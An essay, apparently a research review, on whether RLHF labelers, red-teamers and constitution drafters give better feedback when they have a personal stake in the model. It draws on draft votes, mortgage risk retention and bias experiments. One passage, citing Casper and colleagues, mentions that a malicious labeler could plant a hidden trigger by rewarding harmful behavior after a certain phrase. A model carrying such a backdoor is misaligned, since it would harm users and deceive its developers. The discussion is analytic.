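# Giving feedback providers a personal stake in the model they train

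## How people's judgments train a model, and what counts as a stake

Developers turn a language model into a usable assistant mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model at first only predicts the next word of a text, and it reproduces whatever its source texts contained, including abuse and errors. Developers then use people's judgments to train it to give better answers. A feedback provider is anyone whose judgments help train or correct a model. Labelers rate or compare the model's outputs, red-teamers look for its faults before those faults harm anyone, and some feedback providers write a constitution, a set of principles that the developer trains the model to follow.

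Most of these people work for pay and don't have to use the finished model. Would they produce better training data if they had a stake in the model, meaning a personal gain or loss that depends on how it behaves after training? To answer that, we first need to know what happens to a judgment after the labeler submits it.

### From one comparison to a trained model

In the simplest case, a labeler sees one prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. Someone who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can still say which of two is better. Lambert describes several ways of asking in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But almost every developer reduces these ratings to "chosen" and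 "rejected" before training. When several labelers have judged the same pair, the developer also has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. Coyne (2026) lists this as a separate step in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

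P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that a labeler prefers A. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives 95%.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse. The developer starts with the labelers' choices and adjusts the reward model until it assigns them high probability. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is then about 0.99. If one of the 73 had chosen B instead, the gap would be about 0.94, and the predicted probability of choosing A would fall from 73% to 72%. The effect of one person's answers on the trained model is called pivotality. A real reward model generalizes across many prompts, so one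 answer can have less effect than in this example, or can also change predictions for other prompts.

In the last step, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and that in practice they repeat the whole process. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. With either approach, labelers' judgments shape answers that no labeler has seen.

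A constitution is used at the comparison stage. The developer gives the written principles to a language model, which replaces the labeler in judging which of two outputs fits the principles better. A drafter therefore has far more influence than a labeler, because one sentence about medical advice can affect every medical comparison the model makes, while each judgment by a labeler is one among thousands.

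Red-teamers find prompts that draw harmful answers from a model. The developer can add these prompts to the comparison data and have labelers mark a safer answer as the better one. Casper and colleagues count such adversarial examples among the things that have improved feedback data. The same workers often do both red-teaming and labeling. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic's documents on Claude 3 and Claude 4 describe outside data workers who choose preferred outputs and also test the models adversarially.

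### Who does the work

Developers mostly buy this labor through vendors. The AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Respondents named 28 vendors as employers and reported a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, about $22,600 a year. The organizers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have favored people with grievances, and the sample includes search raters and content moderators as well as people who rate chatbots. The survey still offers a fair glimpse of the ordinary tier of this work. More than half of the workers with a target time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work.

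A better-paid tier has grown up above them. Platforms such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists at rates that reach $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). A more extreme figure appears in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Rates vary widely even within one field. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed advertised rates in law, medicine and finance running from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Actual earnings can differ from advertised rates. The payroll firm Deel puts the US median for AI trainers at $50 an hour for men and $30 for women, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*.

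Much of the work happens outside the United States. India, the Philippines, Canada and Kenya are among the larger markets for AI trainers, according to Deel's figures. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that technology companies often recruit feedback workers from the Global South.

There is no good figure for how many labelers use the models they train, because published surveys of the workforce have concentrated on pay and conditions. Many probably use some chatbot, since the products are so common, but that doesn't mean they use the model they train, or use it for the tasks they grade. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, for which he spoke with dozens of workers according to Longreads, includes a writer he calls Katya. In the Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), Katya's managers tell her only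 that the model she is training belongs to "the client". In her next project, she grades conversations in which the users seem to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing their English. She might well use the finished model, but she would not use it to practice English.

One large group of feedback providers certainly does use the model. Lambert's examples include ChatGPT users who see two answers side by side and pick one, and people who click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many products. They give this feedback unpaid, while doing something else.

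### Kinds of stake

Wages are not in themselves a stake in the sense used here, because a labeler who earns $15 an hour earns it whether the model turns out well or badly. Most performance pay doesn't depend on how the model turns out either. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a red-teaming job with a two-hour limit that paid nothing to anyone who failed to make the model misbehave in time. Those terms gave workers a strong incentive to find a fault but none to care whether the developer fixed it.

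Stakes differ first in their source, which can be exposure to the model, money, or reputation and legal liability. People are exposed when they have to use the model or be governed by it, like a patient who asks a chatbot about her pills or a job applicant whose file a model screens. An employee with shares in the developer has a financial stake, as does a contractor whose bonus depends on the model's later performance. A doctor would risk her reputation or legal liability if she put her name to a set of medical ratings. Ordinary labelers have almost no stake of this last kind. Developers do not publish labelers' names, and one worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey complained that nondisclosure agreements kept the details of the work off résumés.

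A stake can be shared, meaning the labeler does better if the model serves its users better, or adverse, meaning she does better if the model turns out worse. Adverse stakes are not unusual in this workforce. In the same survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other workers. Katya had already lost her content-marketing work to ChatGPT when she was offered work training a model. None of this is evidence of sabotage, and many of the surveyed workers took pride in what they did. But Casper and colleagues describe how a malicious labeler could plant a hidden trigger in a model by rewarding harmful behavior whenever a certain phrase appears, though they think it unclear how feasible this is. One person can also have both kinds of stake. A translator, for example, may want the model to be honest about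 medicine but bad at translation. Even someone whose interests merely differ from other users' may be tempted into strategic misreporting, which means giving answers other than her true judgment to move the model her way.

The size of a labeler's stake is easy to overestimate, because it depends on her possible loss multiplied by her pivotality, meaning how much her own feedback changes the chance of that loss. Suppose a bad answer would cost her $1,000, and one careless click among 100 raises the chance of that answer by one percentage point. Being careful is then worth $10 to her. If there are 10,000 clicks and a careless one raises the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, being careful is worth ten cents, or 24 seconds of her time at $15 an hour. This calculation counts only her own loss, and people who care about other users have more reason to be careful. Still, simply telling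 labelers that they will have to use the model may give them very little to gain by working harder.

Finally, people differ in what they know about how the model will affect them. A nurse may know that her own hospital is about to install it, while Katya could not even have known which product to look out for. Someone between these cases knows that the model will affect her but not how. Philosophers have long discussed an idealized version of this position, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold under them. Full knowledge is rare. Lambert points out that because commercial RLHF is closed, outsiders cannot check whether the trained model reflects the instructions its labelers received. Even a labeler who expects the model to affect her cannot trace how her own answers shaped it.

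### What would make the data better

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement among labelers, which developers and researchers commonly use to judge the quality of feedback, does not show that the data is good, because labelers can all misread a question in the same way. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation teams, and they trace faulty labels to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the labeler's identity. A stake plausibly affects only some of these. It may reduce careless error, but it cannot make an unanswerable question answerable, and on subjective questions it may simply replace one outlook with another.

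Labelers may also have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent labelers from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Having to live with the model might give people a reason to form a real opinion before they answer. That would be an improvement only if their opinion is what the developer wants, which is the issue Coyne's paper addresses.

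Coyne, of the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles that a labeler's judgment can play. In the extension model, labelers answer as the designers would. In the evidence model, they supply independent evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. In the authority model, they act as a sort of small legislature, whose verdicts give the developer a reason to act because of who the labelers are.

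Suppose a man on a prescribed blood thinner asks an assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and a labeler rates two answers. Answer A explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests an alternative to discuss with a pharmacist. Answer B only tells him to see a doctor. The labeler takes a blood thinner herself and expects to use the assistant.

If the labeler's job is to extend the designers' preferences, her own stake in the model's answers is mostly a nuisance. OpenAI's researchers wanted labelers to do this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Suppose the company prefers answer B out of legal caution, but the labeler picks A because it is the straight answer she would want for herself.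 By this standard she has made an error, however sensible her reasons. Shares in the company would give her a reason to pick B. Coyne allows that some designers may want the model to track the medical facts or the community's judgment, and then her stake in the answers could be useful.

Coyne classes questions about medication dosage as evidence about facts, and our labeler's question about a drug interaction surely belongs there too. Her stake gives her a reason to look the combination up instead of guessing, and she may remember a warning that a healthy labeler would never have heard. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in an affected position can often see harms that outsiders miss. But her motivation doesn't give her a knowledge of pharmacology. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical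 errors, even with unlimited time. And if her back hurts, she has a motive to believe that ibuprofen is fine. A pharmacist who could face a lawsuit over the rating would know more, but might choose B even when A is the more accurate answer.

If a developer treats labelers' judgments as evidence about the community, the question is whether people in general think an assistant should give this sort of advice. A labeler asked to estimate other people's views does worse if her own need for an answer influences her estimate. If the developer instead wants her own view, as one member of a representative sample, her stake is part of what the developer is trying to measure, and removing it would distort the result. The mix of labelers still matters, because a pool made up only of patients on blood thinners would misrepresent the public, most of whom don't take them.

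Labelers' judgments can carry authority on the part of the case where reasonable people keep disagreeing, such as how much risk an assistant should let an adult take to get a useful answer. A stake can't make a labeler more or less accurate on that question, because it has no correct answer, but it could affect her standing to decide it. Some hold that affected people are owed a say, but Coyne bases a labeler's authority on random or representative selection, together with the designers' consent. On Coyne's account, that authority is weakened if the people with the most to gain volunteer in large numbers, or if a drug company pays some of the labelers. Authority also doesn't extend to the pharmacology, since a representative panel's vote that the drug combination is safe would not stop it from causing bleeding.

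Coyne recommends breaking a rating into its parts and collecting each from the people suited to judge it. Labelers with medical knowledge would then rate the accuracy of the ibuprofen answer, labelers standing in for the designers would rate its tone, and a representative group would decide how cautious the assistant should be. Common practice is far from this. InstructGPT's labelers had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't specify whose idea of harm to apply, and a reward model then combines everything into a single score. When the labeler on blood thinners clicks A, she may be reporting a medical fact, her own wish or a guess at company policy. If people with a stake chose A more often than people without one in an experiment, that would show that the stake changes the data. The experimenter would still have to specify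 which of those things the click was meant to capture before calling the change an improvement.

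## The case for feedback from people who must live with the result

The belief that people decide better when they must live with the result is much older than AI. About 3,800 years ago, the code of Hammurabi, a king of Babylon, prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) call this the best risk-management rule ever. They argue more generally that anyone whose actions might harm others should have "skin in the game", meaning that they should bear some of the harm.

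They accept the loss of money or reputation instead of execution, provided the loss is large enough to deter. They were not writing about labelers, and whether their rule suits labelers depends on how a stake is supposed to improve what people do. People with a stake might take more care, be more honest, know more, or drop out if they are bad at the job.

### How a stake is supposed to help

The most familiar benefit is that people take more care. Taleb and Sandis want helicopter mechanics to be ready to fly at random in the aircraft they maintain. A mechanic who might be on board tomorrow has a reason to check a bolt twice. Similarly, a labeler who will soon ask the model about her own medication has a reason to fully read both answers she is comparing.

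Taleb and Sandis are more concerned with honesty. A builder knows more than his client, and he can save money on the foundation, where an inspector is unlikely to find the fault. They show with some algebra why the temptation is strongest when disasters are rare. Imagine a fund manager who keeps 20% of each year's gains, pays nothing toward losses, and loses the job after the first losing year. In a simple version of their formula, the manager can expect to earn, in total,

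expected pay = 0.2 × G × F / (1 − F)

where G is the gain in a good year and F is the chance of a good year. The fraction F / (1 − F) is the average number of good years before the first bad one.

Suppose a fund manager receives 20% of each year's gains and is dismissed after his first losing year. A cautious strategy has a 60% chance each year of gaining $2 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. The fund makes an average of $0.8 million a year, and the manager can expect to earn $0.6 million in total before he is dismissed. A riskier strategy has a 90% chance each year of gaining $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $20 million. The fund loses an average of $1.1 million a year, but the manager can expect to earn $1.8 million in total. If he also had to pay 20% of the losses, he could expect to lose $2.2 million in total on the riskier strategy, so he would avoid it.

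A stake can also teach feedback providers what a model is like to use, just as a cook who tastes the soup learns what the guests will taste. Taleb and Sandis think people should be the first consumers of their own products, but they sensibly exempt those who have no use for the product. A barber cannot cut his own hair, and a healthy chemist should not take the cancer drug he makes. Many labelers, like Katya, similarly cannot use the model they help train.

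Withdrawal is the least familiar idea, and Taleb and Sandis complain that economists have neglected it. Bad drivers eventually crash and stop endangering other people. Bad forecasters who bet their own money go bankrupt. Unlike deterrence, withdrawal works even on well-meaning people who don't know they are incompetent, although it can take a long time.

Taleb and Sandis consider their rule necessary for safety but admit that it may not be sufficient. They cite research on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. A stake gives people a reason to avoid harm, but that doesn't help much if they can't foresee the harm.

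James Madison made an older, political version of this argument, about people who write rules, in No. 57 of *The Federalist*, the essays published in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed US Constitution. Critics feared that members of the House of Representatives would sacrifice the many to the few. Madison replied that any law they made would have its "full operation on themselves and their friends", which he thought was one of the strongest bonds between rulers and people. It would give lawmakers common interests with the people they governed, and some sympathy for them. By the same reasoning, people who draft an AI constitution should have to use the model it governs.

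Madison relied on more than this bond, which he listed fifth, after others such as gratitude to the voters and frequent elections. He also asked what would stop members from exempting themselves, and his answer was, above all, a vigilant public. A rule can bind everyone while burdening some people much more than others. If a constitution tells a model to refuse questions about drug doses, the rule applies equally to a healthy drafter and a patient with six prescriptions, but the drafter will hardly notice it. Madison warned in No. 10, which appears in UCF's *Federalist Papers #10 and #51*, that a man's interest would bias his judgment in his own cause. But he saw no way to keep interested parties out of lawmaking, because lawmakers are always parties to some of the questions they decide.

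### When an answer has consequences

Labelers are paid to answer questions, so economists' theory of when people answer questions truthfully is relevant to them. Economists developed it for surveys that estimate the value of things nobody can buy, such as a clean lake. An interviewer might ask whether you would pay $40 more in tax each year to have the lake cleaned. If you don't expect to be charged, you can say yes and feel generous without paying anything. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real "hypothetical bias".

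In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2007) work out how a rational, self-interested person would answer such questions. They call a question consequential if the person thinks the answers might influence what an agency does and also cares about what it does. If either condition fails, all the possible answers are equally good for her, and economic theory doesn't predict which one she will give. On this theory, people with no reason to lie have no reason to tell the truth either, though some researchers had assumed that they would be truthful. Many people are truthful out of habit or courtesy, which the theory leaves out.

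A labeler who will never use the model is in much the same position. She may care about her wages, but she has no personal reason to care which of two answers the model learns to give. Making her use the model would meet one of the two conditions. The other is that she believes her answers affect what the model learns.

In theory, even a tiny chance of affecting the outcome gives someone a reason to answer truthfully. Suppose there are two options, her answer has probability p of deciding between them, and she is better off by D if the one she prefers wins. A truthful answer is then worth p × D more to her than a false one. This is positive whenever p is above zero, so she should tell the truth whether p is one in ten or one in a million.

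By the same calculation, a labeler's stake gives her a reason to report the opinion she has but hardly any reason to form a better one by reading carefully. Clicking on the answer she already prefers takes no more effort than clicking on the other one, so even a tiny gain is reason enough to do it. Careful reading takes time, and, as the earlier example of a $1,000 loss showed, she gains very little from one click among thousands.

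Even her reason to be truthful is weak, because almost any other motive could outweigh it. For example, if she thinks her employer will check her answers against other labelers' answers, she may click on whatever she expects them to choose.

Carson and Groves also show that answering truthfully is the best strategy only for some kinds of question. A yes-or-no vote on a single proposal encourages truthful answers if everyone must pay the tax when the proposal passes. But if a charity plans to pay for cleaning the lake with voluntary donations, anyone who wants a clean lake has reason to say yes to get the appeal started, and then let others give. With three or more options, a person whose favorite has no chance may do better by backing her second choice.

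Asking a labeler to choose between two answers doesn't fully remove her reasons to answer falsely. The developer fits one reward model to thousands of choices, so a false answer to one question might help her get her way on another. If the developer takes the strength of ratings into account, the labeler also has a reason to mark every mild preference as a strong one. Even in economists' own surveys, a field experiment that asked people to choose between options gave mixed evidence on whether this method reveals what people want.

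### Legislators with sons of draft age

Taleb and Sandis endorse the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's proposal that politicians who vote for a war should subject themselves or their families to the draft. Some members of the US Congress have been in roughly that position, because they voted on conscription while they had sons of draft age. In *No Kin In The Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) used these cases to measure how a personal stake affects votes. They collected votes on the draft from 1917 to 1974, a period that includes both world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

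McGuirk and colleagues compared legislators who had draft-age sons with legislators who had daughters of the same age. Only the sons could be drafted, and whether a child is a boy or a girl is a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise have voted alike. The main comparison covers 1,427 legislators and 103 votes. Legislators with a draft-age son supported conscription 56% of the time, against 63% for those whose draft-age children were all daughters. After adjustment for family size and other differences, the gap was 7 to 11 percentage points. The researchers found no difference on votes unrelated to the draft.

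A separate test used the draft's upper age limit. Among legislators with one son, support for conscription was 18.8 points higher when the son was just too old to be drafted than when he was just young enough. A daughter's age made no difference. This is good evidence that the stake itself changed the votes, since a legislator's ideology doesn't change when his son turns 31.

McGuirk and colleagues conclude that these fathers opposed the draft out of self-interest, not because they had learned more about it from casualty reports or other worried families. Legislators' support for conscription rose by about 12.5 points within a year of their youngest son passing the age limit. A father who had learned that conscription was a mistake should have gone on opposing it after his own son was safe.

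It is harder to say whether the stake improved the votes. Most legislators could vote for a draft that put only other people's families at risk, while those with a son who could be drafted shared some of that risk. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had been exposed to the draft, 30 of the 88 votes that went in favor of conscription would have gone the other way, including a 1970 Senate vote that defeated an attempt to effectively end the draft.

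On the other hand, conscription seems to have been fairly popular during the First World War, when legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. If their voters wanted a draft, these fathers represented their sons better than they represented their constituents. A labeler who is supposed to judge what the public wants could make the same mistake if she uses the model herself.

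People evidently can respond to a personal stake that looks small. McGuirk and colleagues put a draft registrant's chance of being killed in battle at about 0.2%, and a legislator had only one vote among about 100 senators or 435 representatives. But a 0.2% chance of losing a son is still a serious risk, and a legislator has far more influence over a law than a labeler has over a model.

Voting against the draft also took no more effort than voting for it. The votes show that a stake can change which side people take, but not that it makes people study a question harder.

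### Lenders who keep part of the risk

The commercial mortgage market provides more useful evidence on care. A bank lends money to the owner of an office building and then sells the loan. A firm called the sponsor pools many such loans and sells securities that pay out as the borrowers repay. If borrowers default, the owners of the lowest-ranking securities, called the first-loss piece, lose money first. Owners of the senior securities lose money only after that piece is gone.

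The buyer of the first-loss piece therefore has the most reason to check the loans. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2019) explain in *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* that this buyer generally knows as much about the loans as the sponsor does and can ask the sponsor to remove bad ones from the pool before the sale. Senior investors know less and benefit from this check.

Before the financial crisis, some of the first-loss buyers shed their risk by selling their pieces to collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are funds that repackage debt. Other investors could not see these sales. Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, compared deals by how much of the first-loss piece went to CDOs within 12 months. The senior securities were significantly more likely to eventually default in deals where more of the first-loss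 piece was sold this way.

This comparison could have cause and effect backwards, because investors who discover that they own bad loans will want to sell. To address this, Ashcraft and colleagues used the fact that some first-loss investors had easier access to CDO funding than others. That access made it easier to sell but should have been unrelated to the quality of a particular pool of loans. The result still held, which suggests that the investors with less to lose had let worse loans through.

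After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required sponsors to keep at least 5% of the risk. Regulators exempted about 60% of the commercial mortgage market. *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2018) compared how exempt and non-exempt loans changed when the rule took effect. Non-exempt loans fell by 3.6 percentage points as a share of the property's value, and the property's income covered the payments by a wider margin. They also ran into trouble less often than exempt loans that looked equally safe on paper, so lenders may have been more careful in ways the usual figures don't capture.

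Because of this caution, borrowers paid interest rates about 0.47 percentage points higher. A stake in avoiding harm can make people too cautious if others bear the consequences, as with the pharmacist who fears a lawsuit. A patient who uses the assistant is better placed to strike a balance, because she suffers from a useless answer as well as from a dangerous one.

Banks with a stake also seem to put in more effort after a loan has gone wrong. *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior*, a study of home loans, found that banks that had kept a share recovered 11 percentage points more of the money, and that their loans spent 12 fewer months in arrears. These outcomes are about the closest measures of effort in this literature.

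But a large stake doesn't always make people look after everyone's interests, because the stake may be in only their own piece of a deal. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) studies a newer market, worth over $100 billion, in which sponsors keep about 18% of each deal on average, including the whole first-loss piece. When too many loans go bad, the contracts divert cash from the sponsor to the senior investors. Sponsors who also controlled how troubled loans were handled changed the terms of more of them and bought more back at full price, which kept the deals from failing the tests that would have cut off the sponsors' cash. Senior investors have done well so far, but Broxterman and colleagues doubt the practice could survive a deeper slump.

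A stake is also less informative when it is required. A sponsor that freely keeps a large share of a deal shows other investors that it trusts the loans. After the 5% rule, every sponsor whose figures Flynn and colleagues could find kept the legal minimum, so investors could no longer learn anything from the amount. A developer that required all its labelers to use the model would likewise lose one sign of which labelers wanted to use it.

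### How much of this applies to labelers

Lenders and legislators differ from labelers in what they can gain by behaving badly. A lender can make a bad loan, sell it to a stranger and keep the profit. A legislator can send other people's sons to war. An ordinary labeler who clicks carelessly saves a few seconds, and she earns nothing extra if the model gives dangerous advice. Taleb and Sandis worry most about people who profit by hiding risks from others, and that worry mostly doesn't apply to her.

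A feedback provider who must use the model might still have a reason to want it to fail, for example because it threatens her job. Having to use it would also give her a reason to want it to work, but that would hardly make up for losing her career.

Madison's argument applies much better to constitution drafters than to someone rating hundreds of pairs of answers, because drafters are more like legislators. There are few of them, a single sentence they write can change a great many answers, and they could write rules that suit people like themselves. But the argument works only for rules that burden the drafters about as much as they burden everyone else.

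Most people would expect a stake to make labelers more careful, and the evidence from lending supports this. But a lender decides on a whole loan and may lose a lot of money on it, while a single labeler has very little influence on the model. The conscription votes give some hope that a stake would still matter to labelers, since people don't calculate p × D before they react to something that matters to them. Experiments in which people train an AI and then have to face it could test whether labelers would react the same way.

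A personal stake doesn't make careless labelers quit the way wrecking his own car might make a bad driver stop driving. A careless labeler gets the same slightly worse model as everyone else, including the careful labelers. She can't tell which of its faults she caused, so she has no reason to conclude that she is bad at the job. Having to live with the model may even drive away the wrong people, because users who notice its faults may stop using it, and then the developer no longer hears from them. To get rid of careless labelers, a developer has to check their work.

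A stake still gives a labeler who already has an opinion about two answers a slight reason to report it honestly, and she loses nothing by doing so. Carson and Groves show that this depends on a feedback format in which she can't do better by exaggerating or voting tactically.

The strongest argument for feedback from people who must live with the result is their better knowledge, because it depends on neither their influence nor their motives. A patient on blood thinners who remembers the warning about ibuprofen needs no incentive to do so, and the warning is just as true if 10,000 other people are also rating answers. But her feedback may then have less effect. If the developer goes by the majority, nine healthy labelers who have never heard of the interaction will outvote her, so the developer has to send her the questions she knows about.

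The conscription study doesn't support the idea that a new stake makes people go out and learn, which leaves only the knowledge they already have. A developer who wants better medical feedback would therefore do better to recruit people who already live with an illness than to tell a random group of labelers that they will have to use the model. A patient would remember the warning just as well without ever planning to use the assistant.

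## The case for feedback from people with nothing to gain or lose

A patient on blood thinners may know more about ibuprofen than a healthy labeler, but she may also want to hear that she can take it. The philosopher Adam Smith gave the classic argument for distrusting judgments like hers in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He argues that people misjudge how important their own interests are compared with other people's. To correct for this, they have to imagine how the situation would look to an impartial spectator, someone who understands it but has no part in it.

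Courts apply a similar idea to judges. A US federal judge must step aside from a case if she owns even one share in a company that is a party to it, no matter how little the share is worth or how fair she believes she can be.

Madison thought lawmakers could not follow such a rule, because every law affects them. Labelers could follow it more easily. Almost everyone has some interest in how a general assistant behaves, but few people have a personal interest in any one question. A developer with thousands of labelers could send the ibuprofen question only to those who take neither drug, much as a court reassigns a case when the judge has a stake in it.

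### How a stake changes what seems fair

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments suggesting that even honest people often can't set their interests aside, which is why Smith's argument matters. Babcock and Loewenstein call this problem self-serving bias, a tendency to believe that what benefits oneself is fair.

Their best-known experiment, published with two colleagues in 1995, used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a crash. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Two participants played opposing sides and read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement, and guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to settle, with $10 of real money to divide and legal fees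 that grew every five minutes. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied.

Participants earned a $1 bonus if they guessed within $5,000 of the judge's award. The motorcyclists still guessed about $42,500 on average and the drivers about $23,900, based on figures that *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) gives as shares of the $100,000. The judge had awarded $30,560. The two sides disagreed just as much about what was fair.

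Other pairs read the same pages but learned their roles only after writing down their answers. The bias disappeared in these pairs, and only 6% of them failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who had known their roles from the start. Since only the timing differed, the stake seems to have changed how people read the evidence. A labeler who knows that she will use the model is like someone who knows her role before she starts reading.

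The size of this effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call their replication successful, which seems to overstate the result.

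Konow also describes a weaker result from the economists Gächter and Riedl. Pairs of people took a quiz and then bargained over about $18, after reading that higher scorers had earned twice as much as lower scorers in the past. Winners thought 64% was a fair share for the winner, and losers thought 62%. In the lawsuit, the two sides' views of a fair division differed by 20 percentage points.

Konow suggests two reasons for the difference. The 27 pages of testimony gave people many facts to choose from, while the quiz came with a ready-made standard of fairness. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, similarly found that background information about a dispute made negotiators more biased. A labeler's stake is therefore likely to do more harm when she has to judge for herself which answer is "more helpful" than when detailed guidelines settle the question.

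Experienced negotiators show a similar pattern. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, studied how teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania chose "comparable" districts for salary talks. The unions chose higher-paying districts than the boards did, and Konow reports that strikes had been more common where the two lists differed most. Autor raises the possibility that some of these negotiators were posturing.

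Even an imaginary stake can bias people's judgment of what is fair. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a study in which students imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. Students who imagined being the ten-hour worker thought that worker should get $35.24 on average, while those who imagined being the seven-hour worker thought the ten-hour worker should get $30.29. In an older study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each team's supporters counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other team's supporters did.

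Giving labelers a stake in the model could make their work worse. A stake too small to make a labeler read more carefully could still make her more biased, because favoring the answer she would like takes no extra time.

### Dividing other people's money

In a 2000 experiment, Konow compared people with and without a stake more directly. Participants worked in pairs, preparing letters for a mass mailing, and each pair's earnings went into a common pot. In some groups, one member of each pair then divided the pot. In others, a spectator who had prepared no letters and received a fixed fee divided it.

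When every letter earned 50 cents, Konow expected people to think it fair to divide the money in proportion to the work. The spectators did so almost exactly, giving on average 49.4% of the money to participants who had done 49.1% of the work. Participants who divided their own pot had done 51.6% of the work and took 64.4% of the money.

In another version, everyone prepared the same number of letters, but the person dividing the money had earned more per letter by luck. Konow considered an equal split fair here, and 87% of spectators chose exactly that. Participants with a stake took 59.2% of the money for themselves.

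Konow then unexpectedly asked these participants to divide the earnings of two strangers, one of whom had the same lucky rate. They had nothing to gain this time, but they still gave the lucky stranger 55.8%. Konow concludes that about 60% of their original unfairness was self-deception, because they had come to believe that the lucky person deserved more. Some may just have wanted to look consistent. Either way, a labeler with a stake in one question might also give worse answers to similar questions that don't affect her.

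### When caring makes people work harder

Dividing a pot of money takes no research, so the experiment could not show whether people with a stake work harder. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) considers jobs that do take research, such as those of social workers, doctors and tax inspectors. These workers decide what their clients get, and their employers cannot easily see how hard they investigate each case. Prendergast argues that employers should often hire biased people, who care about clients more, or less, than the employer does.

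An earlier draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), contains the mathematics. If we ignore mistakes that somebody else corrects, an official's personal reward for working hard is

reward = v × a × (E + N) / 2

Here v is how much she cares about the client, and a is how much hard work raises her chance of deciding correctly. E is what a client who deserves the benefit gains from a correct decision, and N is what an undeserving client gains from one. The formula assumes that half of clients are deserving.

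In an invented example, a doctor has a v of 0.5, and hard work raises her chance of a correct decision from 70% to 90%, so a is 0.2. Patients who need heart surgery gain 100 from a correct decision, and patients who don't need it gain 60 by avoiding it. Her reward for hard work is 0.5 × 0.2 × 80, or 8. If she cared twice as much about her patients, it would be 16.

A tax inspector might have the same v and a. Honest taxpayers gain 20 when he correctly leaves them alone, but cheats lose 60 when he correctly investigates them. His reward is 0.5 × 0.2 × (−20), or −2, so his sympathy for taxpayers gives him a reason not to look closely. An inspector who disliked taxpayers, with a v of −0.5, would have a reward of 2. Prendergast concludes that the tax office should hire the second inspector.

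Complaints strengthen the case for unsympathetic officials. Clients protest only the mistakes that hurt them, so more of the mistakes in their favor go uncorrected. Clients are then better off with a careless official, even if they would value a benefit equally whether or not they deserved it.

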